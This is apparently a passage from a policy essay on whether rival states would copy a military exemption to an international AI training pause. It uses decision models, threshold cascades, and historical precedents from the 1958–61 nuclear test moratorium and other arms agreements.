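The left side is what the rival gains by copying the exemption. In it, *q* is the chance that the exempt state comes to dominate the rival if the rival keeps to the pause, *q′* is that chance if the rival copies, and *D* is how bad domination would be. The right side is what the rival loses by copying. There, *r* is the amount that copying adds to the chance of catastrophe, *K* is how bad the catastrophe would be, and *c* is the harm to the rival from spending money and chips and breaking promises.

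Suppose that *D* is 50 and *K* is 100, so the rival considers catastrophe twice as bad as domination, and that *c* is 2 and *q′* is 0.1.

| | *q* | *r* | Gain from copying | Cost of copying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming exemption, small added danger | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 7 | Copy |
| Alarming exemption, larger added danger | 0.30 | 0.10 | 10 | 12 | Keep to the pause |
| Less alarming exemption, small added danger | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 7 | Keep to the pause |

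If *q* is 0.30, the rival stops copying the exemption once *r* reaches 0.08. If *r* is 0.05, the rival copies it only when *q* is above 0.24. Nobody can estimate either probability to within a few percentage points, so two competent advisers could give opposite advice about the same exemption.

The exempt state's project may create most of the risk, but the rival faces that risk whether or not it claims its own exemption. The rival's decision therefore depends only on what its own project would add. This can lead both states into a race that each considers too dangerous.

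The claimant has some influence over *q*, because a small project open to inspectors would give the rival less reason to expect domination than a large secret one. The rival's own resources determine *q′*. A state without a large data centre could not protect itself by copying the exemption, so *q′* would be almost as high as *q* and the state would gain almost nothing. Such a state would do better to keep to the pause or look for an ally.

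### From one rival to many

Even if every state could tolerate a single military exemption, that exemption might still set off a cascade of others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how cascades can work in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a crowd's action before that person does. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

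The same can happen with exemptions. Suppose five states, A to E, have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, where a threshold is the number of other states that must claim an exemption before that state does. A claims one first, and B follows. Those two claims are enough for C and D, and the resulting four are enough for E, so all five states claim exemptions.

If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, A still claims its exemption, but nobody follows because every other state is waiting for at least two claims. The average threshold has risen only from 1.8 to 2, yet the number of exemptions has fallen from five to one. A survey of how willing states were to copy others would show little difference between the two cases. The outcome depends on whether any state is ready to be the second to claim.

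The pause in the calmer case is still fragile. If a false report persuaded the other states that B had also claimed an exemption, C and D would claim their own. B would then see three real claims and follow, and E would claim last, leaving all five states with exemptions.

Each new exemption may raise a state's estimate of *q* in the worked example, until the state reaches its threshold and copying seems worthwhile. But states wouldn't count all claims equally. An exemption for the United States or China would worry most governments far more than one for a country with few chips, and a neighbour's exemption might worry a government more than either. Granovetter's model also leaves out the possibility that a state gives up its exemption once the others object.

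Roussel and colleagues limit their model to two states because the necessary chips and talent are highly concentrated. They expect that adding players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, based on earlier work on AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

### Four motives for copying

The game models mostly explain copying by fear, but states may have other reasons, and each would respond differently to reassurance.

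In the security dilemma, a rival copies an exemption because it fears that the exempt project could leave it defenceless. Evidence that the project is small, supervised or temporary should make the rival less likely to copy, as should evidence that copying would not help. A frightened government would also have reason to ask for an inspection before it started its own training.

**Legal reciprocity** is the principle that a state need not keep a promise that the other side has broken. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a party to a two-state treaty to suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. Under a treaty with many members, a party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a breach of an AI pause could well do. A rival could also accept the exemption as a valid reading of the treaty and argue that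 every party has the same right to train AI for defence.

This kind of copying may involve no training, because a government can reserve its right to an exemption and leave its chips idle. In the worked example, *r* would then be zero and *c* close to zero. Even a state that would never start a project might do this to avoid seeming to accept unequal terms, so more states would claim exemptions than use them. These claims could still contribute to a cascade if other governments counted them as real, and a state could start training more easily later if it had already announced its right to do so.

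**A pretext** is a reason that a government gives for doing what it already wanted to do. A state that hoped to use AI to expand its power might have signed the pause reluctantly and waited for an excuse to leave. The exemption would then affect when it trained and who was blamed, but reassurance would not change its plans. Katzke and Futerman exclude such states by assuming that governments want only security, but supporters of a pause cannot be sure of that. A government that starts a very large training run within days of the first exemption claim has probably prepared for it. This would be some evidence of a pretext, although a frightened government might have made the same preparations as a precaution.

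A state might also want the rewards that come before the end of the race, such as better weapons or faster economic growth. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes these earlier returns in its model. Such returns would give a state reason to copy a rival's exemption even if it did not expect anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

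Companies, armed forces and voters could all press a rival government to claim its own exemption. Companies with idle data centres would ask why a foreign military could train models while they could not. Generals would warn of falling behind, and opposition politicians would call the government weak. Rendall and colleagues compare today's story of an AI race with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, though some of them probably believe it.

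Domestic pressure can reverse the result of the worked example. A leader who expects to lose office by holding back may see a political benefit in copying the exemption. If that benefit changes *c* from 2 to −4, the loss from copying at *r* = 0.10 falls from 12 to 6. This is less than the gain of 10, so the leader copies even though the danger to the country has not changed.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, and suggest that the American election cycle could favour short-term choices over long-term interest. Their model also leaves out repeated moves, options between racing and pausing, and differences in what each side believes about the danger. Neither their model nor Katzke and Futerman's covers a state that claims a legal exemption but does not use it. The models are therefore most useful for predicting what a frightened and well-informed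 government would do, and may underestimate how many governments would claim an exemption for other reasons.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

A state could feel threatened by a rival's exemption and still decide not to claim its own. Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems to show the opposite. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. The American government considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds, despite the risk of human extinction.

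The result changes if the government considers extinction much worse than defeat. Suppose China would face the same 10% risk of losing control, and that extinction is *x* times as bad as Chinese dominance. The expected harm is 0.1*x* from building and 0.2 × (0.1*x* + 0.9) from holding back, because a Chinese system would have a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of leading to Chinese dominance. Holding back is better once *x* is above 2.25. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens could reach that number, since they would die too.

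People have disagreed before about whether defeat by an enemy is worse than the end of humanity. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing a fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Officials who share that second view might accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI to avoid defeat by a rival.

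Fear of losing control does not always lead to restraint, either. A government may believe that its scientists are more careful than its rival's, and that it could overtake the exempt project and then slow down. It would then expect copying to reduce the danger, so *r* would be negative, and the more it feared losing control, the more reason it would have to copy. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States should build a lead and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that each side would be under pressure to cut corners, and that those who ignore safety may finish first. Their reply is strongest when the two sides are close, because a careful project has no time to spare if its rival is only a few months behind.

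Leaders might also dismiss the danger entirely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers are likely to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen clear evidence of it. Leaders who did so would see the exempt project as ordinary military AI and have little reason to fear domination or extinction. Their decision would then depend on cost, legal principle and domestic politics.

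Public statements suggest that Washington would be quicker than Beijing to copy a rival's exemption, although in the model by Roussel and colleagues the trailing state has more reason to do so. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find little sign that his administration worries about whether superintelligence would obey anyone. They see no clear evidence that China is racing, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is. An American military exemption would be strong evidence that the United States is racing.

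If a rival did hold back out of fear, the state claiming the exemption would have less reason to stop. Similarly, in a game of chicken, the driver who is known to be cautious is the one who has to swerve. A government that publicly said extinction would be far worse than defeat would be telling other states that they could claim an exemption without being copied. It would have more influence if it made clear that it would oppose the exempt project by other means.

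## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a precedent

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later. It is the closest real case to a failed AI pause, because rivals stopped a military programme relying on each other's promises while their armed forces pressed them to continue.

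### A halt without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an introduction to declassified American documents. The wind spread radioactive dust, or fallout, from the explosions, and a huge American test in 1954 exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to it. President Dwight Eisenhower thought a halt to testing would improve America's image, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

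In March 1958, days after finishing a long series of tests, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. That summer, scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and talks on a permanent ban were to open on 31 October. All three countries rushed through more tests before that date, and the Soviet Union ended its own halt to do so.

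Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the United States and Britain had promised to refrain from testing only if the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower could have resumed testing, but he waited, and the Soviet tests stopped. If he had answered each Soviet test with an American one, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

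### Two promises with different conditions

The Geneva talks stalled over inspection. The United States wanted to send inspectors wherever instruments could not tell an earthquake from an underground test, and the Soviet Union insisted on what amounted to a veto over such visits. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American officials came to believe that the Geneva scientists had understated the difficulty of detecting underground tests. Burr and Montford say this belief was mistaken, but it helped critics of the halt, who developed elaborate theories of how Moscow could cheat.

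In August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire two days later and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first.

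The halt continued, but each side now followed its own version of the rules. Neither version made clear whether a test by France, an American and British ally that had not pledged to stop testing, would release the Soviet Union from its pledge.

The United States nearly resumed testing before the Soviet Union did. In late 1959 the administration planned to move quietly towards testing in 1960 unless Soviet negotiators made real concessions, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. The moratorium had already delayed a smaller warhead for the next version of the Minuteman missile. By spring 1960 the negotiators were near agreement on banning all but small underground tests, and a further moratorium would have covered those. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations soured.

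### France tests, then the Soviet Union

France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. On 15 May the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused Britain and America of encouraging the French tests and benefiting from the results. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks* reported that he threatened that his government would leave the talks and resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. The American and British delegates denied helping France or receiving its data.

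France did not test again that summer, but on 30 August Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out its first new test on 1 September. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence had learned of the announcement in advance, but the White House could do little more than draft a reply. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began on 15 September, and waited until the following April to test in the atmosphere.

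| Period | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 to 1958 | 231 tests in the atmosphere | None |
| The halt, November 1958 to August 1961 | Two Soviet tests in early November 1958, also in the figure above, then none | Four |
| September 1961 to the end of 1962 | More than 200 American and Soviet tests | Underground tests from November 1961 |

Before the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested about three weapons a month. Afterwards, the two superpowers tested more than 12 a month. The earlier figure leaves out underground tests, but there were too few to explain the difference. Weapons designers on both sides had nearly three years of untested ideas, and the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. An AI pause could end in a similar burst of training if researchers kept improving their methods while the chips sat idle.

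### What each side did during the halt

A large test series takes months to arrange, so the Soviet Union must have prepared while its diplomats were still negotiating. The British Foreign Office drew this conclusion as soon as the tests began. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that Khrushchev told weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn, though preparations may have started earlier.

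American laboratories wanted to prepare too. In April 1961 the Livermore laboratory in California asked to lay cables and install instruments at the Nevada test site. On 2 May an Atomic Energy Commission official refused because the matter was too sensitive. The refusal probably contributed to Kennedy's delay in resuming atmospheric tests, though he also wanted to limit fallout and criticism.

The United States, however, allowed itself secret experiments with nuclear explosives during the moratorium. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes them in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, which carried out most of them. In June 1959 Los Alamos scientists found that several American warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. The usual way to check was a nuclear test, which the moratorium ruled out.

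The laboratory proposed surrounding a very small amount of uranium or plutonium with high explosive, setting it off, and repeating the experiment with slightly more material each time until a chain reaction just began. Eisenhower approved, with a limit equal to one pound of high explosive. A message to the laboratory dated 31 December 1959 stated that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Eisenhower's public statement two days earlier had mentioned that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, which was accurate but gave other governments very little information.

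Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments from January 1960, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released nuclear energy equal to four-tenths of a pound of explosive. An underground explosion at the five-kiloton limit of the proposed monitoring network would have been about 25 million times larger. Officials kept an announcement ready in case the secret leaked, but few people outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described it in his 1976 memoir.

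Safety was a good reason for the experiments. Warheads of one type that Los Alamos modified as a result fell from a crashing bomber at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and conventional explosives detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification. They wrote for a laboratory with an interest in testing, and they conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a testing halt.

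But the programme also kept the United States readier to resume testing. Within a year of the halt, much of the Los Alamos test team had moved to other work, and the experiments helped rebuild the team. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter's officials decided that a comprehensive test ban should allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT, 250 times the largest at Los Alamos. The negotiations ended without a treaty.

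Eisenhower gave his weapons laboratories the equivalent of a narrow military exemption to an AI pause by deciding that the moratorium did not cover their work. He could do so because the three governments had never agreed on what counted as a test. The Soviet Union did not copy the exemption, but there is no sign that it knew about it, so this does not show that it would have tolerated one.

### Did France cause the Soviet decision?

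Moscow had some reason to object to the French tests. France belonged to NATO, and if it shared its results, the West could keep learning from tests while the Soviet Union held none. The Soviet government also had fair grounds to say that its 1959 pledge no longer applied. The Soviet ally Czechoslovakia complained in a statement circulated at the United Nations that Washington and London had done nothing to make France stop.

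The timing suggests that French tests did not cause the Soviet Union to resume testing. It held back for 18 months after the first French test. In May 1961 it threatened to resume if France tested again, but France did not do so before the Soviet Union resumed. Charles Stelle, the American representative in Geneva, made this point on 9 September.

Moscow's announcement also gave a different main reason for resuming tests, the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies over Berlin, according to *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"* on Realtime1960s, a blog that retells the news day by day. On 9 September Khrushchev said testing could end only if the West accepted his proposals for a German peace treaty and complete disarmament. If French tests had been his main concern, he would more likely have demanded an end to them.

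Soviet weapons designers also had reasons to want tests. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) estimated that the Soviet Union increasingly needed them to develop missile defences and very large and very small warheads. Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. The CIA was judging from outside, and its estimate does not settle how Soviet leaders weighed each reason. Still, the evidence suggests that the Berlin crisis and military demand drove the decision, while French tests supplied an excuse and perhaps made resumption easier to defend.

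Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviet tests was closer to copying out of fear. An American memorandum written during the moratorium, held in State Department records, had warned that without inspection the Soviet Union might be testing undetected while the United States was not. The Pentagon had also wanted to resume for years, and the Soviet tests gave it the argument it had lacked.

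The United States gained diplomatically by letting the Soviet Union break the moratorium first. In July 1961, India had declared that any state that resumed testing would be mainly responsible for the consequences. The day after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, advised giving neutral countries a day or two to react (*Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, 1961). When the United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, its allies supported it, and the reaction in India, Egypt and Indonesia was milder than Washington had expected. Lucius Battle, a State Department official, attributed this partly to the Soviet Union having resumed first (*Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*).

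### The partial ban of 1963

The talks continued, and the two sides narrowed their differences over inspections but did not agree. The United States first asked for 20 visits a year to suspicious sites and later considered eight to ten enough. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager to reach some agreement.

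On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a partial ban that needed no inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbade tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where distant instruments could detect them, but allowed them underground. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty once Kennedy met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and underground tests became routine.

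France and China refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and tested in the atmosphere for years, but the superpowers did not resume atmospheric testing. They could tolerate outsiders' tests more easily because both could keep developing weapons underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. An AI pause that exempted every party's military might also last because each party could keep developing military systems, and it might do as little to reduce the danger it was meant to prevent.

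### The present halt

The largest nuclear powers are again observing a testing halt without a treaty in force. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and China and France in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 and promised not to test unless the United States did.

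Some states outside this group did test. India exploded several devices in May 1998, and its rival Pakistan responded with its own tests before the end of the month. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the larger powers resumed testing in response.

On 30 October 2025, Trump wrote that because of other countries' programmes he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" (TRT World, *Trump orders US to start testing nuclear weapons*). Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, so Trump might have meant either nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other delivery systems. The day before Trump's statement, Putin had announced the test of a nuclear-powered underwater drone, which involved no nuclear explosion.

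What "on an equal basis" means depends on disputed claims about what other countries have done. In 2019 the head of American military intelligence said Russia was probably conducting very small nuclear tests. Washington also accuses China of a test in June 2020, and the US nuclear weapons agency repeats the accusation (NNSA, 2026). China says it has kept its moratorium. As in 1960, part of the argument is over how small an explosion has to be before it stops counting as a test.

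After Trump vowed to resume nuclear tests, Putin asked his officials on 5 November 2025 for proposals on preparing Russian ones. His defence minister said that the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya could host them at short notice, according to TRT World's *Putin gears up Russia for nuclear tests after Trump vows resumption*. China urged Washington to respect the halt in testing. Experts whom Losey (2025) consulted for Defense News expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has already held more than 1,000 tests, so its rivals have more to learn from new ones.

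A year later, neither the United States nor Russia had announced a nuclear explosion. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of foreign tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had still not made clear whether explosive nuclear testing would resume. Aircraft and ships gathered near Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, but the Barents Observer's Nilsen (2026), in *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»*, took them to be there for flights of a nuclear-powered missile. On 24 September Moscow called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium but said it still observed its own. In an interview with Kommersant, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov repeated Putin's warning that any test would bring "proportionate" countermeasures, according to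 Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

So far, the United States has claimed a right to resume nuclear testing, and its rival Russia has prepared to follow but has not done so. Russia can wait because it would probably learn of an American test within hours.

### How far the case fits an AI pause

The lack of inspection is the closest parallel to an AI pause. In 1961 American officials could not rule out hidden Soviet tests, and this doubt became an argument for resuming tests even before Moscow did. A military exemption that closed data centres to inspectors would create similar doubt, even in a pause that began with inspections. Unclear rules would add to this doubt. If a pause did not define which experiments count as training, each government could decide, as Eisenhower did, that its own work fell outside the ban.

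If a state outside the pause trained a large model, a party might also accuse a rival of benefiting from it, as Tsarapkin did over nuclear tests, and use this as an excuse to resume its own training. Drafters could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what the parties may do if an outsider trains such a model, which the Soviet and American promises of 1959 did not specify.

Preparation during the halt would probably matter more for AI than it did for nuclear testing. The Soviet Union needed months to set up its test series, which gave intelligence agencies a chance to detect the preparations. A government could prepare data and training code in ordinary offices. If it already had a large cluster, it could then exceed the draft treaties' cap within hours of starting a training run. Rules about chips would therefore protect a pause better than a promise to give notice.

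The largest difference is that nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or releases radioactive material, so other governments soon detect a serious return to testing. A device set off in a large underground chamber produces a much weaker signal, though, which is why NNSA ran its Nevada experiment. A training run produces no comparable signal, so an exempt state could train for months before a rival had proof, and an innocent state could be under suspicion for just as long.

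Nuclear tests also produce data that engineers must still turn into weapons. Both superpowers kept their arsenals throughout the moratorium, and American designers had tested the main ideas behind the next generation of missile warheads before it began. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, Kennedy could therefore wait two weeks to follow, and seven months to test in the atmosphere, without putting his country at immediate risk. A finished AI training run, by contrast, produces the model itself, which its owner can copy at once and use for hacking or research within days. Rivals would have less time to wait before responding, and more reason to start their own run on suspicion.

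Finally, fallout made testing unpopular even in countries that had no stake in the Cold War, and public opinion turned against the Soviet Union when it resumed first. Training an AI model causes no visible harm, so the first government to claim a military exemption might face much less anger than Khrushchev did, unless the parties had agreed beforehand to treat an exemption as a breach.

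## What happened in other agreements when one party claimed military need

Governments have also claimed a military need to escape arms agreements other than the nuclear test moratorium. In some cases rivals or neighbours followed within days, and in others nobody followed for decades. The table compares eight cases from six agreements.

| Case | Kind of act | Claimed need | Who followed, and when | Did the agreement survive? |
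|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, 1938 | The United States uses an exemption clause | Japan, an outsider, might be building larger battleships | Britain, France and Germany accepted a higher limit three months later, the Soviet Union in July and Italy in December | Yes, with a higher limit, until war began in September 1939 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | American withdrawal | Defence against terrorists and hostile smaller states | Russia renounced another treaty the next day and presented new weapons in 2018 | No |
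| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019 | American withdrawal | Russia had already broken the treaty, in Washington's view | Russia ended its own moratorium in August 2025 | No |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 2025 | Withdrawal by five states | Defence against a Russian invasion | Four states acted together in March, and Finland joined them two weeks later | Yes, with about 160 parties |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | North Korean withdrawal | Protection from the United States | Nobody by the end of 2025 | Yes |
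| The same treaty, 2021 | Australia plans to use an allowance for submarine reactors | Submarines that can stay at sea for longer | South Korea won American approval four years later | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1970s to 1992 | Secret Soviet violation | None in public | The United States did not | Yes |
| The same convention, revealed in 2001 | Disputed American use of an allowance for protective work | Understanding the weapons that others might use | No state openly did | Yes, but without inspections |

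Eight cases are too few to estimate how often rivals copy an exemption, and they are not a random sample. Historians remember agreements that broke down publicly but may have little record of exemptions that everyone tolerated. Several of the cases also involve the same two rivals, Washington and Moscow.

Four of the eight cases are withdrawals rather than exemptions. When one side leaves a two-party treaty, the other has nothing left to obey, so these cases may overstate how readily a rival would copy an exemption. On the other hand, a state gives up less by copying an exemption than by copying a withdrawal, because it keeps the benefits of membership.

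### Larger battleships

The parties to the London Naval Treaty of 1936 negotiated a military exemption in advance. The United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons, but Japan had walked out of the talks and was not bound by the limit. The parties therefore added an "escalator clause", Article 25 in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. If an outsider exceeded the limits, a party could depart from them as far as its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, then consult them on keeping the change small. Three months after the first notice, every party gained the same freedom unless they had agreed otherwise.

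On 12 February 1938 Japan refused to disclose its naval building plans. According to a chronology on ibiblio, it argued that sharing information would not lead to fair disarmament without limits on the size of navies. Hull (1938), the US secretary of state, admitted in a telegram of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded its limits. Later that month he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept reports that it had exceeded them. He also insisted that the United States would accept no upper limit on its own ships.

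The reports were correct. Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons. American naval intelligence assumed 45,000 tons and learned the real figure only after the war, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020).

By 1 April the United States had given formal notice. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit (Papers Past's *Naval Force*). According to a British comment in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938), there was "no sort of reason for following suit" because nobody in England could imagine a war with America. Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that it could compel Japan to build bigger ships (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*). Japan had by then been building *Yamato* for almost five months,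 so a rival that blames another party's exemption for its own programme may have started that programme long before the exemption.

The consultations ended on 30 June, when the United States, Britain and France raised the limit to 45,000 tons and Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain. Duff Cooper, who headed the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower limit but could not get agreement on one, and that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938). The Soviet Union accepted the new limit in July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938), and Italy did so on 2 December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

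The clause partly worked. The United States at first refused any ceiling but accepted one three months later, so the duty to consult probably had some effect. However, the new ceiling was 29% higher, did not bind Japan, and did not ensure that the signatories were honest. Germany declared the *Bismarck*, then under construction, at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced more than 41,000.

War ended the treaty. Article 24 let a party at war suspend its obligations, and Britain did so on 3 September 1939, in a note that the U.S. State Department (1939) passed on to other governments. The United States was still neutral, but on 2 October, 29 days later, Hull (1939) suspended all American obligations too, on the grounds that several other parties had done the same.

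### Missile defences and missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The limits were meant to keep each side open to retaliation, so that neither would gain by striking first or need ever more missiles. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he argued that the treaty kept the government from protecting Americans against future terrorist or missile attacks. He was claiming a need to defend against third parties, and Russia had to decide whether to believe him.

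In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision* (2001), Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russian missiles could get through any defence. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that Russia was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (Acronym Institute, 2002) reproduces the statement.

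Russia appeared to copy the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty within a day by renouncing START II, but Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the step "more symbolic than substantive". START II had never taken effect, and Bush and Putin had signed a treaty that superseded it three weeks earlier. Moscow had tied START II to the ABM Treaty in 2000, hoping to give Washington a reason to keep both. The threat failed because the Bush administration no longer cared much about losing START II.

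Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote on the same day that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia. For years he seemed right, and both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association suggested at the time that Moscow was calm partly because it did not expect an American national missile defence soon. On 1 March 2018, Putin presented new strategic weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal (TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). They included the nuclear-powered missile and underwater drone whose later tests have contributed to the current dispute over nuclear testing.

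It is hard to say how much of this the withdrawal caused. Work on one of the weapons, a gliding warhead, went back to the 1980s. Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* points out that American defences could not stop an arsenal of Russia's size. Moscow still worried about how capable those defences might become. Russia built weapons to get past a missile shield rather than a copy of the American one, and an observer who looked only for copying in the first ten years would have concluded that nothing had happened.

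The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations, according to PBS's *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles*.

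Putin then announced that Russia would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, and invited Washington to reciprocate. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the United States and its NATO allies rejected the offer almost at once. They believed that Russia had already deployed its missile, so a freeze would have protected a Russian advantage. Later the US Army sent a missile launcher to the Philippines for exercises. The treaty had banned launchers of that range, and Russia warned that the deployment would end Russian restraint. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium "no longer exist", as quoted by TASS.

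Experts still disagree about who is to blame for the end of restraint on intermediate-range missiles. The Moscow Times (2025) quotes the analyst Dara Massicot, who blames the Russian cruise missile and points out that Russia used the Oreshnik before blaming the West. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thinks that Washington should have taken up a more detailed Russian proposal of October 2020. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, lists both American deployments and the state of Russia's own missile programmes among the causes. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* (2025) noted that Russia announced the end of its moratorium as Putin was saying that Oreshnik production was increasing.

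The effects have spread beyond the two original parties. Germany plans to develop missiles with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres together with France and Britain, and expects the first systems from 2027 (Khaama Press, *Russia Warns German Long-Range Missile Sites Would Become Legitimate Military Targets*). In September 2026 Moscow objected to American launchers in Norway and said its strategic forces were planning for wartime strikes on such sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites*, 2026).

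### Five neighbours of Russia leave the Mine Ban Treaty

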